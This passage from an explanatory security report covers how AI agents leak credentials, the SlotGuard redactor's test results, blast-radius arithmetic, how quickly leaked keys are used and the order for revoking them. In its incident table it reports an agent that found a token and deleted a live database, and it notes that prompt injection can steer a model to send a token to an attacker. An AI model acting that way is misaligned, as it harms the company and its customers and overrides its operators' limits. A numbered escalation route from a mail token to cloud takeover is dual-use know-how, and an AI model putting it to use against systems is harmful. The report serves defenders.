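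Rules about tools and destinations can't stop every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders, such as a public GitHub repository. A credential proxy wouldn't have stopped the leak in the 2025 incident that Ganesan recounts, because the proxy would have added the GitHub token both to the agent's requests to read the private code and to its requests to publish it. If a token can reach private repositories, a person or program has to inspect text before the agent publishes it.

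### When thieves attack the vault

A vault or proxy gathers credentials from many files into one place. A thief who breaks into the small company's gateway gets every credential stored there without searching transcripts or mailboxes. Jin and colleagues call their own broker "a high-value target".

An early example comes from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and run small applications called Spaces. Owners can store API keys in a Space's settings as "secrets". According to Kenney and colleagues, Hugging Face announced on 1 June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to these secrets, and advised affected users to replace them. They caution that the announcement doesn't show that the intruder copied or used every secret. Users still had to treat their keys as exposed, even if they had handled them carefully.

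The software that forwards requests is also a target. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a router program that many companies run themselves. Jin and colleagues class this as a supply-chain compromise, an attack on software that other programs depend on. A company's copy of LiteLLM often holds keys for several model hosts and processes every prompt sent through it, so malicious code in it can collect both the keys and the prompts. The usual advice to keep keys in one well-guarded gateway therefore depends on the company knowing what code the gateway runs.

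CapSeal's protection depends on the operating system keeping the broker separate from the agent and on the attacker not having full control of the machine. A company can make both more likely by running the broker on another computer, or at least under another user account, so that an infostealer running as the agent's user can't read the broker's files. Jin and colleagues also suggest putting the broker in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor memory that researchers have proposed for routers.

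A hosted vault may well be more secure than one that a small company runs itself, but a break-in there could affect many customers at once, as the one at Drift did.

Central storage makes cleanup after a leak easier because the company has a list of the keys a thief could have reached and one place to enter new ones. Anthropic's vaults pass the new credential to running sessions without a restart, but somebody still has to revoke the old one.

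### SlotGuard: hiding keys without breaking the task

A proxy protects only the keys registered with it. If a user pastes another key into the chat or the agent finds one in an old .env file, the harness still sends it to the model host. Redaction removes such secrets from the text before it leaves the machine, but an agent often needs the text that a redactor removes.

Xia and Park presented a redactor called SlotGuard at a workshop in July 2026. It runs on the user's machine, between the harness and the model host, and replaces private text in two ways.

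File paths, email addresses and similar details become typed slots, labels that show what kind of thing they stand for. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The model no longer sees the names of Alice, her company or Bob, but it can tell that the file is a PDF in a folder called "legal". SlotGuard derives the identifier behind each slot as follows:

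$$u = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{type} \parallel \text{value})$$

HMAC is a function that turns text and a secret key *k* into a short code. The same path gets the same code throughout a session, so the model can follow it from step to step. SlotGuard picks a new *k* for each session, so nobody can match codes across sessions.

SlotGuard replaces a credential with a random string in the same format. A fake GitLab token, for instance, would still look like a GitLab token, but its random part would reveal nothing about the real one. SlotGuard keeps each real credential and its replacement in a table on the user's machine. When the model writes a command with the fake credential, SlotGuard puts the real one back before the command runs.

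In a test on 200 synthetic sessions containing 852 planted credentials, SlotGuard prevented every credential from reaching the model host in a form that could be read or reassembled. It keeps a record of how protected values and their fragments relate to each other, so it can catch credentials that appear in pieces, for example in two separate messages. Without this record, it would have missed the 200 credentials that appeared in pieces, or 23.5% of the total.

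Xia and Park then gave four models 200 tasks, with the text either unchanged or redacted in one of three ways. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Unchanged text | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
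| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction replaces a path with the word PATH and a key with API_KEY. A model that has to open a file then writes a command containing PATH, which doesn't work. It may also conclude that the key is missing and stop. Each model completed only five of the 200 tasks. The typed placeholders in the fourth column are labels such as "API_KEY" with a code attached, which software can turn back into the original. They helped, but they don't look like paths or keys and may not fit where a command needs one.

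Generic redaction also removed file paths, which many computer tasks require, so the 2.5% doesn't predict how a tool that removes only credentials would perform. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, the full version of SlotGuard completed ten, while a version that kept the typed slots for paths but dropped the synthetic credentials completed six. Synthetic credentials seem to help, but 12 tasks are too few to say by how much.

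SlotGuard is fast enough to be practical. Its standard rules take about 14 microseconds per step, and an optional small model that looks for sensitive file names takes about three quarters of a second.

The zero-leak result is harder to apply to real work because the researchers generated the transcripts and knew where each secret was, whereas real sessions contain formats nobody planned for. SlotGuard recognises many secrets by their format or the text around them, and such scanners can miss an ordinary password, as Apiiro's tests showed. Xia and Park say SlotGuard isn't guaranteed to find every sensitive value. They haven't compared it with the secret scanners companies already use, tried it on real companies' transcripts, or tested whether a determined reader could work out hidden values from the surrounding text.

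SlotGuard also assumes that the user's machine is safe, so it doesn't protect against an infostealer. Xia and Park add that it can't stop prompt injection from sending data out. If planted text gets the model to send its fake token to an attacker's server, SlotGuard may replace it with the real token before the command runs. A credential proxy that checks the destination would refuse that request if someone had registered the token with it.

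## The damage from one leak: an agent with twenty keys

Companies have lost control of agents' credentials in very different ways, and with very different results.

| Case | How the keys got out | Abuse seen | How far it spread | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skills, tested by Chen and colleagues | Scripts printed them into the context | None could show, because the credentials were fake | 520 of 17,022 skills | A credential proxy, or redaction of program output |
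| Claude Code's saved approvals | Developers published the settings file | None reported | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 public files | Variable names in commands instead of the secrets themselves |
| Model hosts and resellers, tested by Moore | Outsiders copied prompts | Yes, with planted AWS keys | At least three hosts and several resellers | A credential proxy, or redaction before sending |
| OpenClaw | An infostealer copied the agent's files | None reported | One agent | A system keychain, in part |
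| Aoki | An infostealer collected login files | None shown | Unknown | Sessions bound to the device, in part |
| Salesloft Drift | Thieves took tokens from the vendor's cloud | Yes, bulk copying of customer data | Hundreds of organisations | Approved addresses and narrower scopes |
| PocketOS | The agent found a token in a file | The agent deleted the live database | One company and its customers | A token without the right to delete volumes |

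In the published accounts, a usable copy of the key already existed, often in a place the owner had forgotten or never knew about. None of the accounts describes anyone guessing a key or breaking encryption.

The cases differ most in the evidence of abuse. Outsiders are known to have used stolen credentials in only two of them, Moore's test and the Drift theft, and Moore's AWS accounts were empty. The lack of reported abuse in Apiiro's case is weak evidence that none occurred, because Apiiro examined files rather than account activity.

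A separate count suggests that the Claude Code leak exposed many working credentials. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian searched everything developers had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they later removed. It found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The settings file therefore leaked far more than Apiiro could find by searching only what was still public. The monthly number fell by 92% between April and October 2026, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

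No single limit would have helped in every case. A credential proxy keeps keys out of program output and prompts, but at Salesloft the thieves broke into the place where the tokens were stored.

### Counting the keys a thief can reach

Because one key can lead to others, an owner has to work out the blast radius of a leak in rounds. Start with the set of leaked keys, $K_0$. Look at everything those keys open and add every credential a thief could get there. Then do the same with the larger set:

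$$K_{n+1} = K_n \cup F(K_n)$$

$F(K_n)$ is the set of credentials that a thief can find or obtain using the keys in $K_n$. The calculation ends when a round adds no new credentials, and the blast radius is everything the final set gives access to.

The table below lists the twenty credentials that the small company's agent holds. The links in the last column are invented, but they are ordinary ones, such as a password in a server's settings or a token a colleague posted in chat.

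| Credential | What it opens | Which of the other nineteen a thief can get there |
|---|---|---|
| Mail access token | The mailbox, for an hour | Main cloud account, by password reset |
| Mail refresh token | The mailbox, until revoked | Mail access token; main cloud account, by password reset |
| GitHub token | The company's code | Build system token |
| SSH key | The live web server | Live database password, payment key |
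| Package token | The company's published packages | None |
| Build system token | Automated build jobs | Package token, second cloud account |
| Live database password | Customer records | None |
| Test database password | Test records | None |
| Reporting database password | Sales figures | None |
| Main cloud key | Servers, backups and a store of secrets | SSH key, live and reporting database passwords, payment key |
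| Second cloud key | The test environment | Test database password |
| Domain name key | The company's web and mail addresses | Main cloud account, by redirecting mail and resetting the password |
| Payment key | Charges and refunds | None |
| Model key | Paid use of the model | None |
| Backup model key | Paid use of another model | None |
| Team chat token | Staff messages | GitHub token |
| Issue tracker token | Bug reports and pasted logs | Test database password |
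| Web search key | Paid searches | None |
| Error monitoring key | Error reports | None |
| Maps key | Paid map requests | None |

Half of these credentials give no access to any of the others, but the mail tokens could expose many of them. For example, if somebody opened the main cloud account with the agent's email address, an attacker who has only the mail refresh token might be able to reset that account's password.

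1. The thief exchanges the refresh token for an access token. This works if the mail service doesn't also require a secret that identifies the agent's program.
2. They search the mailbox for bills and find one from the cloud provider.
3. On the provider's login page, they enter the company's address and ask for a password reset. The provider emails a link.
4. They open the link, set a new password and log in as the account's owner.
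5. In the account's store of secrets, they find the SSH key, the payment key, and the passwords for the live and reporting databases.
6. They use the SSH key to enter the web server. Its settings contain the live database password and the payment key, which they already have, so the search ends.

One token has given the thief the same access as seven of the twenty credentials, while a leaked maps key would have given them the access of only one. If the cloud account had required a second factor, the thief would have failed at step 4, unless the provider sends the code to the same mailbox.

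The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes attackers who found AWS keys with read-only access in a public storage bucket and gained full control of the account in under ten minutes. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, which apparently describes the same break-in, reports that they repeatedly edited a small program in the account until they could take over an administrator's identity. Strictly read-only keys can't edit programs, so the owner had probably granted more rights than the name of the keys' access policy suggested.

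The search for further keys doesn't need a skilled person. *AWS Security Digest #260* summarises experiments in which AI agents started with one leaked AWS key, found credentials for another account in a bucket, and used them to reach stored data, all in about a minute. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, in autumn 2026 Amazon caught attackers who ran agents on Artex, an open-source tool for testing security. The attackers told the agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Cybernews also reports that the thieves in Moore's test were using Artex by November.

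### One agent or five

The company could divide the twenty keys among five agents, with four keys each. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of a leak in a year, however many keys it holds, and a leak exposes every key that agent holds.

A single agent then exposes 0.05 × 20 = 1 key a year on average. Five agents expose 5 × 0.05 × 4, which is also 1. The chance that at least one of them leaks is higher:

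$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The company should therefore expect more leaks, but each exposes at most four keys instead of twenty. If the leaks are independent, the odds of all five agents leaking in the same year are about one in three million.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how damage grows with the number of keys. A thief can often do more with two keys together than with each alone, and twenty keys form 190 pairs, while four form six. Suppose the damage from a leak equals the square of the number of keys exposed together. The expected damage per year is then 0.05 × 20² = 20 units for the single agent and 5 × 0.05 × 4² = 4 units for the five. If one thief gets the keys of every agent that leaks in the same year and combines them, the expected damage for the five rises to 4.8 units.

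No study cited here has measured how damage grows with the number of keys, so using the square is an assumption. If damage grew in proportion to the number of keys, dividing them among five agents would not change the expected damage. If every leak cost the same, perhaps because the investigator's fee is the largest item, the expected cost would be five times as high with five agents as with one. But a 5% chance of a leak may be too high for an agent that does a fifth of the work. With a 1% chance each, the five agents together would leak about as often as the single one, and the expected damage would be 0.8 units.

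The calculation also assumes that the leaks are independent. If the five agents run under one user account on one laptop, an infostealer can copy all their files at once. When every leak happens this way, the company again has a 5% chance of losing all twenty keys, and the expected damage returns to 20 units. Sending all five agents' prompts through one router has the same effect if the keys leak from the router.

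A partly shared risk is more realistic. Suppose an agent's 5% consists of a 2% chance that somebody copies the shared disk and a 3% chance of a leak that affects that agent alone. Ignoring years with more than one leak, the expected damage is:

$$0.02 \times 20^2 + 5 \times 0.03 \times 4^2 = 10.4$$

The disk accounts for 8 of those 10.4 units, so moving the agents to separate machines would help more than dividing the keys further.

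Keys that give access to other keys cause the same problem even on separate machines. If the company divided the work by subject, the links in the table of twenty credentials would make some leaks much larger than others.

| Agent | Its four credentials | Credentials within a thief's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Two mail tokens, team chat, issue tracker | 14 |
| Code | GitHub, packages, build system, error monitoring | 6 |
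| Records | Three databases, payments | 4 |
| Infrastructure | SSH, two cloud accounts, domain names | 8 |
| Research | Two model keys, web search, maps | 4 |

The office agent looks the least dangerous, since it only reads and writes messages, but it has the largest blast radius. The expected damage is now:

$$0.05 \times (14^2 + 6^2 + 4^2 + 8^2 + 4^2) = 16.4$$

That total is most of the way back to 20. The company can recover much of the gain by closing the routes from one credential to another. Requiring a second factor on the cloud account stops the password reset, which leaves nine credentials within the office agent's reach and lowers the total to about 10.7. Also revoking and replacing the GitHub token that a colleague posted in chat cuts the office agent's reach to five credentials and the total to about 7.9.

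These figures count a maps key and a customer database password as equally harmful, which they aren't. They also leave out the extra model keys that five separate agents would need. The list of links is more useful to a company because it shows which ones to cut.

### How soon thieves use a leaked key

Several researchers have leaked AWS keys on purpose and measured how long it took for someone to use them. Their results range from seconds to days, largely because they started timing at different points.

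In hrbrmstr's canary test, the decoy servers issued new temporary credentials to anyone who requested a fake .env file. The thief's script also requested the settings files of Claude Code and Cursor, so it was looking for agents' keys as well as Amazon's. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a test in which researchers left canary keys in .env files on an exposed server that looked like part of an AI system. Both tests measure how long a thief waits to use a key after getting it.

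Other tests also count the time a thief takes to find the key. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes how the security company Entro posted working AWS keys with limited permissions on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. For Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), researchers put a live key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that in 2024 the security company Permiso left a key for Amazon's AI service in a file on GitHub.

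| Test | When the clock starts | First use |
|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr | The server issues the key to the thief | 10 seconds, on two different days |
| CyberDesserts | The thief reads the file | About 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Entro | Researchers post the key | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Codatus | The repository becomes public | 6 minutes at the earliest |
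| Permiso | Researchers post the key | Within minutes |

How soon somebody uses a leaked key depends a good deal on where it leaked. In a test by Cybenari, summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, somebody used keys from npm packages in under a minute, keys from GitHub after about two minutes, and keys on a web server after about two days. The two days include the wait for somebody to find the file, so they don't conflict with hrbrmstr's ten seconds. The figures for a particular site are less reliable. Cybenari measured about two minutes for PyPI, where developers publish Python packages, whereas Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports several hours in a test by Clutch Security.

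The first use of a leaked key is often only a check that it works. In the Codatus test, outsiders used the keys 139 times, and 126 of those uses came from one operation that only confirmed the keys worked. Only five uses went further and listed the account's contents. Some of those who try leaked keys aren't thieves. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site that tracks attacks, found that a single company made almost all the attempts on a key posted to GitHub.

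After checks in the Entro test, one visitor asked how much the account was spending, and another asked which AI models it could use. Visitors then made hundreds of attempts to run models, all of which failed because Entro had set the permissions to block them.

All these tests used AWS keys, which are easy to check and turn into money, so a mail token or a database password may stay unused for longer. Most of the keys were also in places that bots search all day, unlike a transcript on a laptop. Moore's test is the closest to a transcript leak, and thieves tried some of the keys in it within hours.

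### Expiry against fast and slow thieves

These delays can be used to estimate how much an expiry date helps. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime *L* and first uses it after a delay *d*, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if the delay is longer than the lifetime.

| Delay before use | 10-minute token | One-hour token | One-day token | Key with no expiry |
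|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, as in hrbrmstr's test | 98% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 17 minutes, as in Entro's test | 0% | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 days, as with an old transcript | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Temporary credentials didn't slow hrbrmstr's thief, whose script tried them immediately. A company would need tokens that expire within seconds to defeat such a script, but most tasks take longer than that.

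Expiry does help against the many thieves who test a key quickly but exploit it slowly. Permiso's key attracted visitors within minutes, but the heavy use came about 40 days later, when somebody ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days. In the CyberDesserts test, thieves were still checking the keys 17 hours after the researchers shut the server down. Of the 139 uses Codatus recorded, 38 came after the repositories were private again. One-hour tokens would have ended nearly all of this later activity. But if a thief had added a new user in the first hour, as Moore's thieves tried to do, expiry wouldn't have removed that user.

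The cloud provider may not react in time. GitHub reported the Codatus keys to Amazon, which restricted them 4.5 to 9 hours after they became public. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that those restrictions still permit many damaging actions, and that 88% of the leaked AWS credentials Truffle Security tested were still active. CyberDesserts puts the usual delay in Amazon's activity log at 5 to 15 minutes, by which time the faster thieves have finished their first checks.

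A canary credential can give an earlier warning. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of Artex in AWS. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and tested only one attack tool. Still, a canary costs little, and a thief who assesses every key in a transcript is likely to try it.

### Revoking twenty keys after a transcript leak

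If a canary in the agent's context raises an alarm and the company can't tell which of the twenty credentials were in the stolen transcripts, it should stop the agent and save an offline copy of the transcripts as a record of what the agent printed. Then somebody should start revoking the credentials from a clean device.

The first keys to replace are those that give access to other keys. If the company changes its database passwords while the thief can still get into the cloud account where they are stored, the thief can read the new ones.

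| Order | Credentials | Why at this point | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both mail tokens, domain name key | A thief can use them to reset other passwords | Forwarding rules, recent reset emails, changed domain records |
| 2 | Both cloud keys | They open servers, backups and stored secrets | New users, new keys, a changed owner's password |
| 3 | GitHub, build system, SSH and package credentials | A thief can use them to plant code that steals the replacements | New workflows, added login keys, recently published packages |
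| 4 | Payment key, live and reporting database passwords | They expose money and customer records | Refunds, payouts, large exports |
| 5 | Team chat, issue tracker, error monitoring, test database | A thief can search them for more secrets | Searches and downloads |
| 6 | Both model keys, web search, maps | The main risk is a bill | Spending since the leak |

Some companies will need a different order. If the payment key can send money out, a second person should revoke it while the first deals with the mail. A model key belongs in the second group if it can read stored conversations, because those may contain every other key. If a log shows that the agent printed only three credentials, the company should start with those three and anything they give access to.

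The order above disables the most dangerous keys much sooner. If each credential takes five minutes, one person needs 100 minutes to disable all twenty. In this order, the five credentials in the first two groups are disabled after 25 minutes. In a random order, disabling those five would take about 88 minutes on average.

Revoking a key before its replacement is in place stops whatever depends on it. Only the agent depends on the mail, chat and search credentials, so the company can revoke them at once. The live database password is harder to revoke because the company's website probably needs it. If there is no sign of misuse, an administrator can create a second database user, switch the website to it and then disable the old one, which leaves the leaked password working for a few more minutes. If somebody is already copying records, a short outage does less harm than leaving the password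 active. For AWS keys, the SANS contributor advises creating new ones and deactivating the leaked ones. An administrator can switch a deactivated key back on if an important program turns out to need it, but can't restore a deleted one.

Some credentials also take more than one step to secure. Revoking a refresh token may leave the current access token working until it expires, so the company should also end all of the mailbox's sessions. The cloud account needs a new password for its owner and a second factor in addition to new keys, because new keys alone won't lock out a thief who got in through a password reset rather than with the agent's key.

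After revoking the agent's twenty keys, the company has to look for other credentials that those keys exposed. A thief who had the mail and chat tokens for an hour may have found a colleague's password for the accounting system, for example. The company should search the mailbox, chat, issue tracker and code for secrets, revoke any it finds, and repeat the search in whatever those secrets open. Agents also leave secrets in less expected places. Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found them in agents' memory files and in the handoff and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub.

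Deleting the copies can wait until all of this is done, and there may be many of them. Infobae reports that GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single software image on Docker Hub.
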